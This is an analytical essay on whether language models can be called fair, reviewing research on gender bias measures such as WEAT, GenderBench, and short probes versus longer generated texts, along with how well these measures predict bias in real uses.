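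Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, points out that chance complicates this. Suppose a plate has a 99% probability of breaking in every kind of fall. It is surely fragile, although no kind of fall would definitely break it. Language models are like this whenever software draws words at random. Vetter solves the problem by counting individual possible events, each with a definite result, instead of kinds of event. For a model, that means counting possible outputs over the whole range of uses.

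An evaluator can calculate a model's overall tendency to produce unfair output by averaging its rates of unfair output across uses, weighting each rate by that use's share of all outputs. Vladimirova and colleagues found stereotyped words in 23% of one model's stories and 4% of its memos for the worst-affected groups. If those were the model's rates of unfair output in the two uses, its overall tendency would be 21.1% when 90% of its outputs are stories and 5.9% when 90% are memos. It would meet a 5% limit only if memos made up at least about 95% of its outputs.

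People can call a glass fragile without specifying the range of cases they mean, because they share a rough idea of how glasses get knocked about. They have no similar shared idea of which uses count when judging whether a general-purpose model is fair. Its developer might count the uses it advertises, or the uses that its records show. A regulator might give hiring far more weight than stories because losing a job matters more than reading a dull story. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, argue that calling something "biased" always implies a standard. In decisions about people, a law or a benchmark can supply that standard, but they think that nothing supplies it in the general use of language models. They prefer to ask what position a model's text expresses, and who shaped that position. They overstate the point, since a handover note with the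 wrong pronoun is wrong by a clear standard. For stories and advice, though, they seem right that someone has to choose the standard and defend it.

The disposition argument is therefore close to the shorthand reading, in which "fair model" means "model that gives fair results in these uses". Both need a list of uses, and both explain a model's unfairness by the unfairness of its outputs. The analogy with fragility is also imperfect, because anyone can see that a glass has broken without knowing what it was for, but judging whether "she" is an unfair word for a nurse requires knowing the task.

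A model's tendency to produce unfair text exists before anyone uses the model, and it helps explain why many companies that license the same model get similar stories. If one model produces unfair text more often than another in every proposed use, it has the worse tendency, however much weight each use gets. An evaluator who has measured only a few uses would still need evidence that the result holds for the others.

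### A definition for generated text

Yeo and Chen (2020), in *Defining and Evaluating Fair Natural Language Generation*, turn the idea of a tendency into a formula. They start from individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar treatment, and apply it to prompts. A generation system C is fair if, for every pair of prompts u and v,

|E[b(C(u))] − E[b(C(v))]| ≤ d(u, v).

Here b gives each output a bias score between 0 and 1, E is the average over the outputs the system might produce, and d measures how different the two prompts are. "The woman works as" and "The man works as" differ only in gender, so d should be small, and their continuations should have nearly the same average bias score.

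Yeo and Chen tried this on two early language models, GPT-2 and XLNet, with eight sentence openings and 25 continuations of each. They scored each occupation by how far its embedding pointed in a "female" direction. For GPT-2, the average score was 0.096 after openings about women and 0.009 after openings about men. When they repeated the scoring with embeddings from which other researchers had tried to remove gender stereotypes, the averages became 0.040 and 0.018. The gap shrank by about three-quarters although the model and its sentences had not changed, so much of the measured unfairness depended on which embeddings were used for scoring.

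The verdict also depends on d. The formula applies to each pair of prompts, not to the averages. On the first set of scores, GPT-2's averages for "The woman has a job as" and "The man has a job as" differ by 0.125, and no two of the eight openings differ by more than 0.137. GPT-2 would therefore pass for these openings if the evaluator allowed a difference of 0.15, and fail at 0.10. Yeo and Chen leave both b and d to the evaluator, and sensible choices depend on the task. "She has chest pain" and "He has chest pain" may call for different medical advice, but not different degrees of politeness.

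Because the formula covers every pair of prompts, it needs no weights for different uses. But this also means that one bizarre pair is enough to make a model unfair, even if the model is fair on all the others. In practice, an evaluator would have to decide which prompts to test, which brings back the problem of the range.

Yeo and Chen themselves observe that a system that answers every prompt with the same sentence is fair by their definition, but not useful. Both averages are identical, so the left side of the formula is zero. This would be true even if the sentence were "Women are too emotional for engineering", because the definition only compares how the system treats different prompts.

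Fair representations have the same loophole, since a representation that is identical for all people is independent of gender. Yeo and Chen suggest looking for the most useful system that satisfies the fairness condition, much as Zemel and colleagues try to keep all the information except gender. But a system that is useful for telling stories may be useless for writing handover notes, so an engineer who follows this advice has to know what people will use the text for.

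## Do measures taken on the model predict unfairness in use?

An evaluator can measure bias in a model's embeddings without building anything, but checking even a few uses takes considerable work. If these measures reliably predicted unfair results in many uses, that would disprove the milder reading of Barocas and colleagues' claim, which is that nobody can learn about fairness by examining the model alone. Researchers have tested for this link since about 2020, mostly on models far smaller than those behind today's chatbots.

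### The word embedding association test

The best-known intrinsic measure is the word embedding association test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories.

The tester first chooses two lists of target words, such as jobs stereotyped as male and jobs stereotyped as female, and two lists of attribute words, such as "he" and "him" in one and "she" and "her" in the other. The tester then measures how close each target word is to each attribute word by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To calculate it, the tester multiplies the two embeddings' numbers pair by pair, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the embeddings'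 lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96.

For each target word, the tester subtracts its average cosine similarity to the female words from its average cosine similarity to the male words. The figures here are invented.

| Target word | Average cosine with "he", "him" | Average cosine with "she", "her" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
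| surgeon | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| nurse | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| secretary | 0.35 | 0.55 | −0.20 |

The average difference is 0.15 for the first two jobs and −0.25 for the last two, so the lists are 0.40 apart. Dividing 0.40 by the standard deviation of the four differences, 0.206, gives an effect size of 1.94. The highest possible value is 2, and zero means neither list of jobs leans more toward the male words than the other.

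Because of that division, the score reflects how cleanly the two lists separate rather than how strong the associations are. Halving every difference in the table would leave the effect size at 1.94, but a system built on the embedding might then behave quite differently. The score also depends heavily on the choice of word lists.

Caliskan and colleagues used WEAT to show that embeddings contain associations like those psychologists find in people. Other researchers then began using it to measure how biased a system would be. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, call this "a somewhat muddy logical journey". They counted 34 papers from the main conferences since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences, and knew of no research confirming that a lower score led to a fairer application.

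### Embeddings in working systems

To test that assumption, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hundreds of models. For each embedding, they recorded the WEAT score, trained a working system that used the embedding, and measured how unequally the system performed. They then reduced or increased the embedding's bias and repeated the process. One way they reduced it was to remove some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" from the training text.

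One type of system identified whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" refers to the physician. If "she" replaces "he", the pronoun still refers to the physician, but a biased system may choose the secretary. The extrinsic measure was the gap in performance between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that go against them. The other systems detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, and the researchers compared their performance on tweets aimed at different groups.

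None of these experiments consistently showed the clear positive correlation that would be expected if WEAT were a good predictor. For pronouns, there was a moderate positive correlation when the embeddings were made with word2vec and none when they were made with fastText. For hate speech against women and men in English, there was no overall relationship. As WEAT rose, the gap between the two groups in the share of hateful tweets that the systems caught widened under one way of altering the embeddings and narrowed under the other. In Spanish, no experiment on gender showed a positive correlation.

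The Spanish test also had to account for grammatical gender. *Ciencia* (science), *geometría* (geometry), *escultura* (sculpture) and *novela* (novel) are all feminine nouns, and words of the same grammatical gender tend to lie close together. A literal translation of the English word lists would have given misleading scores, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote new lists.

Their English lists had a different problem. They measured whether male and female words lay nearer to career or family, maths or the arts, and science or the arts, but the pronoun sentences were about physicians and secretaries. An embedding could associate mathematics with men without associating secretaries with either gender. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with word lists drawn from each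 task's data. For pronouns, the lists contained the jobs in the test sentences and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". Katô and Miyao made 45 versions of the embeddings, with varying amounts of bias, and calculated how similarly WEAT and the extrinsic measures ranked them.

| Word lists used for WEAT | Correlation with gender gap in resolving pronouns | Correlation with gender gap in detecting hate speech |
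|---|---|---|
| From the task's own data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

The first figure is strong evidence against the view that intrinsic measures never predict anything. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues evidently got their result partly because they compared two different biases. But Katô and Miyao also used expanded versions of the matched lists to make some embeddings more biased than others. Their experiment shows that moving "nurse" toward "she" changes both the test score and the system's mistakes, but the test might still fail to rank embeddings that several companies had trained independently.

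Even with matched lists, a pronoun system built on an embedding with a WEAT score of zero had a performance gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Katô and Miyao therefore warn against using WEAT in place of the direct measure.

They suggest that hate speech is harder to predict because a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful, as when someone quotes an insult to object to it. Resolving a pronoun in these sentences, by contrast, means linking "she" to one of two jobs, and WEAT measures almost the same link.

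### Models that read words in context

Word2vec and fastText give a word the same embedding wherever it appears. Language models adjust the embedding to the surrounding text, so "nurse" has different embeddings in "the nurse said" and "to nurse a grievance". In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) tested 19 language models, including BERT and GPT-2. They compared a version of WEAT and two measures based on word probabilities with the results of toxic-comment detectors and the tone of text the models generated.

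For each measure, the researchers calculated how much a model's scores varied between groups, then checked whether models with more variation on one measure also had more on another. For gender, the correlations between the WEAT version and four extrinsic measures ranged from −0.12 to 0.21. A measure of how much naming a group changes the probability of words such as "happy" did slightly better in some cases, with correlations from −0.28 to 0.54. A test that compares the probabilities of stereotyped and other sentences had negative correlations with stereotyping in generated text about women and men, but none was statistically significant.

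Here too, the correlation sometimes improved when both measures tested for the same kind of bias. The WEAT version used pleasant and unpleasant words, while several extrinsic measures were about toxicity. When Cao and colleagues substituted toxic and non-toxic words, the correlation with toxicity in generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender. With one of the toxic-comment detectors, it rose only from −0.12 to 0.04. The 0.91 comes from 12 models, because the other seven weren't suited to generating text, and with so few models, a single unusual one can change the correlation considerably.

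*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports a similar result for systems that predict people's occupations from online biographies. An intrinsic measure taken on the same biographies accounted for about 57% of the variation in the extrinsic measure, compared with 2.5% when the intrinsic measure was taken on the pronoun sentences. In all three studies, the intrinsic measures that predicted best used words or texts from the task. This is useful to an evaluator who already knows the task, but it is closer to Barocas and colleagues' position than to a verdict on the model alone.

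Other studies of the period also had mixed results. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) compared 28 models that fill in missing words and found only one significant correlation after the models were trained further for a task. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared only five models and found that a version of WEAT was closely related to gender bias in predicting occupations, while some other intrinsic measures were not.

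Such small samples can't rule out a moderate link. A correlation must reach about 0.46 to be significant at the usual 5% level with 19 models, and about 0.58 with 12. The extrinsic measures are also unstable. In a small test by Cao and colleagues, the share of GPT-2's sentences with negative sentiment rose from 4.6% to 15.6% when the temperature was raised from 0.5 to 1. No measure taken on the weights could have predicted that change, because temperature is a setting of the system that runs the model.

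### What happens to a bias during further training

Until a few years ago, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on examples of that task. If a model's biases survived this step, correcting them once at the start would help everyone who later fine-tuned it. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) call this idea the "bias transfer hypothesis" in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*.

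They tested it on RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in missing words. One task was to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The researchers first measured how strongly RoBERTa associated each occupation with "she" or "he". They then fine-tuned it and compared how often it correctly predicted each occupation for women and for men. Before they intervened, the two measures had a correlation of 0.43 across occupations. For a second task, detecting toxic comments, the correlation was 0.59.

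Bias measured in the model was linked to unfairness in use, but reducing that bias hardly changed the unfairness. A standard debiasing method weakened RoBERTa's association of jobs with gender, but however strongly the researchers applied it, the fine-tuned system still recognised male surgeons at 1.3 times the rate for female surgeons. They also replaced the weights with random numbers, which removed everything RoBERTa had learned from its first training. After fine-tuning, the gaps between men and women followed nearly the same pattern across occupations as in the original, with a correlation of 0.93.

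Steed and colleagues think both measures reflect the same culture. Web text and the biographies used for fine-tuning both associate surgeons with men, so a model's associations can indicate where a system will go wrong without being the main cause. In their analysis, a 10% rise in the share of women among an occupation's biographies went with a 6.5% rise in how often the system recognised women relative to men. A sizeable reduction in the model's association went with a change of only 0.5%.

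Other results in the paper show that the original model still matters. Some systems flagged harmless comments containing the word "gay". When the researchers deleted every mention of such group terms from the fine-tuning data, the pattern of false alarms disappeared only in the version that started from random weights. The version that started from RoBERTa kept almost the same pattern, probably because it had already learned from web text how people use those words. Balancing the numbers of male and female biographies didn't remove the occupation gaps either.

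Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) had more success by fine-tuning a model instead of editing embeddings. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, they corrected the model's bias while fine-tuning it on one task, then fine-tuned it on a second task with no correction. They conclude that the benefit carries over. Lower figures in the table mean less bias. The first two rows compare false alarms for different groups, and the last row shows the gender gap in resolving pronouns.

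| Second task | No first task | First task without correction | First task with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Hate speech on Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Resolving pronouns | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

In the first two rows, most of the improvement came from training on another task first, even without the correction. The further gain from the correction was smaller than the variation between training runs. In the last row, training first on predicting occupations widened the gender gap, and the correction reversed only part of that increase. The evidence for the correction is better when both stages used the same kind of data. On Gab posts, it lowered the false-alarm measure from 17.7 to 10.0. Jin and colleagues say that developers may still need to check the final system for bias.

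The two studies are compatible. Steed and colleagues altered general associations and found little effect on later tasks. Jin and colleagues trained away a particular kind of mistake and found that some of the benefit lasted when the same mistake was likely in the next task.

### Women in the text and women who use the system

All these experiments measure how well a system handles text about women. A woman who uses the system may care more about how well it handles text she writes. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue that fairness is about how well a system handles its users' own text, and that a model's associations have no necessary connection with this.

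Their thought experiment concerns a program that judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. People live in the north, south, east and west, and each group uses another group's name as a complaint. Southerners, for instance, say "northern" when they dislike something. The program learns that "northern" is negative, which looks like a bias against northerners. If an engineer removes the association, northerners gain nothing, because they never use the word. The program serves southerners worse, because it has lost a clue about what they mean.

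A model's associations with a word affect the group the word names only if members of that group use the word more than other people do, or use it differently. Cabello and colleagues doubt that this is common, except with slurs that a group has reclaimed. They cite research on Chinese social media in which the names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a writer was a young woman. Correcting a model's associations with those names would help the singers' fans more than the singers.

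They also measured associations and fairness in 13 models. The three association tests linked "he" and "she" to sixty occupations. The fairness measure used answers from an earlier study, in which women and men had supplied the missing last word in sentences such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to". They compared how often a model's first guess matched the women's answers and how often it matched the men's. They report only whether each correlation was positive or negative, but their published scores are enough to calculate its size. The gap between the two groups' match rates has a correlation of 0.19 with one of the two association tests that use embeddings and −0.05 with the other.

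This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The largest gap between women and men was 1.63 percentage points, so there was little unfairness to predict, and 13 models are too few to detect a moderate relationship. The association tests also gave conflicting results. A model called ALBERT leaned strongly toward "she" on one test and toward "he" on another, so at least one of those tests must be a poor measure.

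This is also hard to count as a result about use. Guessing the next or missing word is what the model does by itself, so both measures being compared are measures of the model. The study suggests that a model's associations are a poor guide to how well it predicts women's and men's language, but it doesn't show how either measure relates to a hiring tool or a handover note. The thought experiment is more persuasive because it gives a reason to expect that the two kinds of bias won't always occur together.

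However, the objection has limits for generated text. If a girl asks a chatbot for advice and the reply is about women, a bias in what the model writes about women is also a bias in how the system treats her as a user.

### Association tests for chatbots

The studies described so far involved older models, which developers mostly adapted by fine-tuning. People usually adapt a current chatbot by writing instructions, which does not change its weights. A bias in the weights might affect the results more in this case, because no later training has overwritten it. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that some studies of prompting and summarising found stronger links between bias in the model and unfairness in use than the studies of fine-tuning did.

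Outsiders usually can't inspect the embeddings inside a commercial chatbot, so *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turns the association test into a prompt. The model has to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each word in a list. In another version, the list contained seven humanities subjects and seven sciences, and the model chose between "girl" and "boy". GPT-4 typically wrote "girl" seven times, five of them after humanities subjects, and "boy" seven times, five of them after sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, on a scale where 1 is a perfect stereotype and 0 is no association.

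*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025) reports tests of eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, that found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 had done well on older tests. On one set of questions that lacked the information needed to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time instead of falling back on a stereotype.

The researchers then asked whether the associations predicted decisions. In one example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and assigned one of them to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. It tended to give management to Ben. Across all the stereotypes, the odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.68 times as high at an association score of 1 as at a score of 0. If the chance were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1.

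This is the best evidence that an association test can predict what a modern chatbot does, but the design favours a positive result. Bai and colleagues put both tasks in the same prompt so that they could pair each decision with a score. This meant that GPT-4's own list of words was already in the text when it assigned the workshops. Having just written "Ben" after "management", it may have been more likely to pair the two again. Running the tasks in separate conversations would remove that influence.

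They also wrote the decisions to match the associations, which probably helped for the same reason that matched word lists did. The results also depended on how they asked. GPT-4 was less biased when it saw one profile at a time and had to answer yes or no. Asked that way, it agreed 91% of the time that female students should study science. An employer who compares candidates side by side might get more stereotyped advice than one who asks about each candidate separately.

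Bai and colleagues report that their test predicted GPT-4's decisions better than embeddings did. But the embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small, so the comparison doesn't measure how well GPT-4's own representations would have predicted those decisions.

It is also doubtful that a prompted test is intrinsic. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) defines intrinsic bias as bias in a model's representations and extrinsic bias as bias in its outputs. By that standard, Bai and colleagues' test is extrinsic, even though it is designed to detect associations that a model's explicit statements would not reveal. If an extrinsic measure must also involve a specified task, the test is neither intrinsic nor extrinsic, because writing "girl" or "boy" after each school subject in a list is not a task that anyone needs done.

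The label matters because a prompted test measures parts of the system as well as the weights. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reran the test with and without a setting that makes a model write out its reasoning before it answers, and found that reasoning reduced the bias for some stereotypes. A score that depends on this setting describes the model in a particular configuration. If the score predicts decisions, that is good evidence that short prompts are useful for testing systems, but weaker evidence that they can be used to judge the weights.

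Other recent work gives little reason to use one kind of test to predict another. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how much models agreed with stereotypes in Nepal with how often they completed sentences in line with them. The correlation was consistently weak and often negative. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) states its main finding in its title and describes a growing tendency to treat bias as a family of context-dependent measurements.

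*Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some of the conflicting results to poor comparisons, such as Cao and colleagues' use of one method to score stereotypes in a model and another to score them in its text. The paper instead uses the same measure of occupational gender bias before and after prompting, on models such as Llama 3 8B. It reports that discrimination persists after prompting, which fits the idea that instructions leave more of a model's bias in place than fine-tuning does. This design can show whether a bias about nurses persists after prompting, but predicting an unfair loan decision from that bias would be a much harder test.

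### What a weak correlation says about the model

A lower score on a standard association test is poor evidence that a hiring tool or toxicity filter built on the model will treat women better, so it doesn't justify calling the model fairer. A test matched to the task can give developers a useful early warning, but they need to know the task first.

The philosophical lesson is more limited. When a blood test fails to predict a disease, we usually conclude that the test is bad, not that patients can't have the disease. WEAT might likewise miss a tendency that the model really has. Steed and colleagues' false alarms about the word "gay" are an example. What RoBERTa learned in its first training clearly affected the later system, although debiasing and scrubbing had given quite different indications of how much the model mattered.

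Even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that a model itself can be unfair, because an embedding could predict unfair decisions without being unfair. The results therefore bear only on the milder reading, and they support a weaker version of it, in which models contain some relevant information but the standard measures extract it unreliably.

Lazar and Stone's position is largely unaffected, because their principle concerns how accurately a model predicts for disadvantaged groups, and most of these studies measured which words go together. Cabello and colleagues' comparison of guesses for women and men comes closest to what the principle concerns. But applying the principle also requires knowing whether developers could have made the guesses for the worse-off group more accurate, which can't be determined from a correlation between two existing scores.

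## Do short gender tests predict bias in longer texts?

A developer who distrusts association scores can test a model's outputs instead. A program can score answers to short questions immediately, while collecting and analysing thousands of bedtime stories takes much longer. The short questions are a good substitute only if models that do well on them also write less biased stories.

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether short tests predict bias in longer texts, looking at gender and occupation. Gender and occupation bias was the subject of about 17% of bias evaluations in one review. Lum and colleagues call the usual short tests "trick tests", contrived scenarios that reduce bias to a simple link between a person's gender and a model's answer. They want evaluations based on realistic uses and tangible effects instead. Lum and Anthis also worked on *The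 Impossibility of Fair LLMs*.

### One short test and three longer tasks

Their short test uses 40 occupations, half done mostly by women and half mostly by men. The model receives two words, such as "carpenter is". The researchers add up the probabilities of eleven male next words, such as "he" and "boy", and of eleven female ones, then rescale the two totals to sum to 1.

The rescaling can make a very small preference look large. In ordinary English, words like "he" and "girl" rarely follow "nurse is". If the male words had a total probability of 0.0003 and the female words 0.0007, the rescaled figures would be 0.30 and 0.70, although the model would write something else 99.9% of the time.

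For the longer tasks, the models wrote three kinds of text about each occupation:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job
- a user persona, which is a sketch of an imaginary customer that designers use when planning a product
- a short paragraph, full of pronouns, for people learning English

The researchers collected at least 30 texts for each occupation and task. They counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and as female otherwise. They dropped texts with no gendered pronouns, so a story that uses only "they" has no effect on the results.

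They tested three sizes of Llama 2, four sizes of Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral. They could not get next-word probabilities for GPT-4 or Mixtral, so they ran the short test on only the other seven models.

### Neutrality, skew and stereotype

For each occupation, let p_m and p_f be the shares of texts about a male and a female. Let p_s be the share in which the character's gender matches the majority in that occupation, and p_a the share in which it doesn't. With O occupations, the three metrics are:

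neutrality = (1/O) Σ |p_m − p_f|

skew = (1/O) Σ (p_m − p_f)

stereotype = (1/O) Σ (p_s − p_a)

In the short test, the rescaled probabilities replace the shares. The counts below are invented, with 30 stories for each of four occupations.

| Occupation | Mostly done by | Stories about a girl | Stories about a boy | p_m − p_f | p_s − p_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Women | 27 | 3 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
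| Receptionist | Women | 24 | 6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Carpenter | Men | 9 | 21 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lawyer | Men | 18 | 12 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Neutrality is the average of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which is 0.5. A higher neutrality score means a less balanced model, despite the name. Skew is −0.3 because the stories are about girls more often than boys. Stereotype is 0.4 because the characters mostly have the expected gender.

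A model can do well on one metric and badly on another. If a model made every story about a girl, its stereotype score would be 0, because the nurses and receptionists would fit the stereotype and the carpenters and lawyers would go against it. Its neutrality would be 1, the worst possible score, and its skew would be −1. Lum and colleagues treat the lowest value as the least biased even when it is negative, so by their rule this model would have the best possible skew. That is a strange way to choose a model, and it affects some of their comparisons.

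### No better than chance at choosing a model

The table gives the rank correlations between the short test and each longer task. A value of 1 would mean that the seven models rank in the same order on both.

| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one scored as least biased on the short test, but it was the least biased in only three of the nine longer comparisons, as often as expected by chance. Among all seven models, the one that scored as least biased on the short test was never the least biased in the corresponding longer task. Nine independent random choices among seven models would all be wrong about a quarter of the time, so this isn't evidence that the short test is worse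 than chance.

The study is also weak evidence that the short test is useless. It covers seven models from only two families. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Random variation between stories is a smaller worry, because with 30 stories for each of 40 occupations, the margin of error on a model's skew is at most about 0.06.

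The longer tasks didn't predict one another either. Averaged over the three metrics, the correlation across all nine models was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises.

The short test was better at predicting how one model treats different occupations. Lum and colleagues checked this for the three Llama 2 models. When they averaged over ten wordings of the prompt on both sides of the comparison, all nine correlations for skew were between 0.33 and 0.66, and with 40 occupations anything above about 0.31 is statistically significant. For stereotype, the correlations were between 0.67 and 0.89 for personas and language exercises, but negative for bedtime stories. Lum and colleagues describe the correlations as mostly close to zero, and many are, especially when they averaged on only one side.

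The negative figures may simply reflect different overall leanings toward male or female in the short test and the stories. For example, the short test might give male words 90% of the time for carpenters and 60% for nurses, while only 40% of carpenter stories and 20% of nurse stories are about boys. In both, carpenters are male more often than nurses are. Yet the short test looks stereotyped about carpenters but not nurses, while the stories look stereotyped about nurses but not carpenters. A short test can therefore give some information about which jobs a model associates with women, even if it is a poor guide to which model to use.

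Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) published an earlier version. It covered seven models, without GPT-4 and Mixtral, and measured stereotyping with a separate short test about whom a pronoun refers to. The 2025 version drops that test and takes all three metrics from the "carpenter is" prompt. The 2024 version reported "no correspondence" between short tests and realistic ones. The 2025 version makes weaker claims, which fit the evidence better. It reports no significant correlation and concludes that there is not yet evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as proxies for bias in real use.

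Both versions are also limited to one kind of bias, in English, with two genders, and the models they tested are now several generations old. The researchers chose the "realistic" tasks themselves, partly from media reports about how people use chatbots, and did not measure effects on readers. They warn that a language teacher should not choose a model based on these tests, and should test the intended use instead.

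### Newer models and other benchmarks

Studies of later models have mostly had similar results. Many use the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a multiple-choice test in which the right answer is often that the text doesn't give enough information. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) turns BBQ questions into story openings. In one, a man and a woman leave graduate school. One of them plans to marry and adopt children, and the other has a chance to work for an uncle. In the multiple-choice version, the model must say who chose a different career. In the story version, the model continues the text, and GPT-4 then identifies which character got which role.

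Across ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bias in the multiple-choice answers didn't predict bias in the stories. The estimated relationship was close to zero in English and slightly negative in Korean. Within a family of models, the more capable ones tended to be less biased on the multiple-choice test but more biased in stories, so a developer who used only the test could conclude that bias was falling when it was rising in stories. These scores combine gender with other subjects, such as age and religion, so they don't show whether this holds for gender alone.

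A much larger comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of having too few models. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that bias tests often ranked the models inconsistently. BBQ's results for gender agreed more closely with its results for race than with another benchmark's results for gender. The design of a test seems to affect the rankings more than the group it asks about.

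Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than on other bias tests. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. A model may answer "John" because it has learned a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model, and an improvement may mean only that the model has become better at reading comprehension.

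Even the answer format can reverse how models rank on bias. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three small models 360 of BBQ's gender questions as multiple choice, as statements to rate for agreement, and as open questions. Mistral 7B was the most biased with multiple choice and the least biased with open questions, where the models more often declined to pick either person. Three models are too few to show how common such reversals are, but the result shows that two short tests with the same content can disagree.

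Work on anti-Muslim bias suggests that bias in one task better predicts bias in another when the tasks are similar. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested six models on completing texts directly, completing them after writing out their reasoning, and making decisions as agents. Across individual prompts, bias scores for direct completion had a correlation of 0.61 with scores for completion after reasoning, and 0.34 with scores for agent decisions, a less similar task.

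### Poor tests or no general level of bias

If pupils' scores on a short quiz don't predict their essay marks, the quiz may be bad. A teacher could replace it and still believe that some pupils are better at essays than others. But if pupils' marks on three essays don't predict one another either, the teacher has reason to doubt that being "good at essays" is a single ability.

The low correlations among stories, personas and language exercises therefore matter more to the textbook argument than the failure of the short test. That test, two words followed by a count of pronouns, is crude, and somebody may well devise a better one. But if a model's behaviour in stories really is unrelated to its behaviour in personas, even a better short test for stories would not predict personas. Results from nine models make it reasonable to suspect that the two are unrelated, but don't establish it.

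Even if this result is true, it doesn't establish Barocas and colleagues' claim that "fair model" is meaningless. A model could have one tendency when writing stories and another when writing personas, and both could be properties of the model. The result best fits the shorthand reading, on which "fair model" is incomplete until the speaker names the uses. It also supports Anthis and colleagues' advice to evaluate models in particular contexts, but not their stronger claim that fairness across all contexts is impossible.

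### GenderBench and its 14 probes

*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) starts from the variety of results and combines 14 separate experiments, called probes, with 60,469 prompts in total. These produce 19 measures of unequal outcomes, stereotyped reasoning, and the balance of women and men in generated text. Pikuliak ran the probes on 12 models in March 2025 and converted the scores to a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The table shows the range across the models for some of the measures.

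| What the model does | What the score measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to a job applicant with a decision | Gap in acceptance between women and men | 0.00–0.03 |
| Picks the best CV from a list | Preference for one gender | 0.01–0.10 |
| Writes references and staff reviews | Gendered vocabulary | 0.00–0.02 |
| Says whether it agrees with a stereotype | Agreement | 0.02–0.08 |
| Judges a quarrel between a man and a woman | Preference for one gender | 0.13–0.63 |
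| Says who is likelier to make a remark, men or women | Stereotyped choices | 0.11–0.69 |
| Writes a character with a given occupation | Stereotyped gender | 0.57–0.84 |
| Writes a character with a given occupation | Imbalance between women and men | 0.08–0.23 |

The models did well in most decisions about people and badly when they invented characters. They wrote too many women overall and put men mostly in stereotypically male roles. Pikuliak warns against relying too much on the good results for decisions, because GPT-4o still showed some bias when it chose between CVs.

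When asked whether they agreed with stereotypes, all twelve models rejected nearly every one, but they still tended to give each character the gender that people associate with that character's job. Direct questions would therefore have been misleading. The same models used almost no gendered vocabulary in business letters, so results differ greatly even among longer texts.

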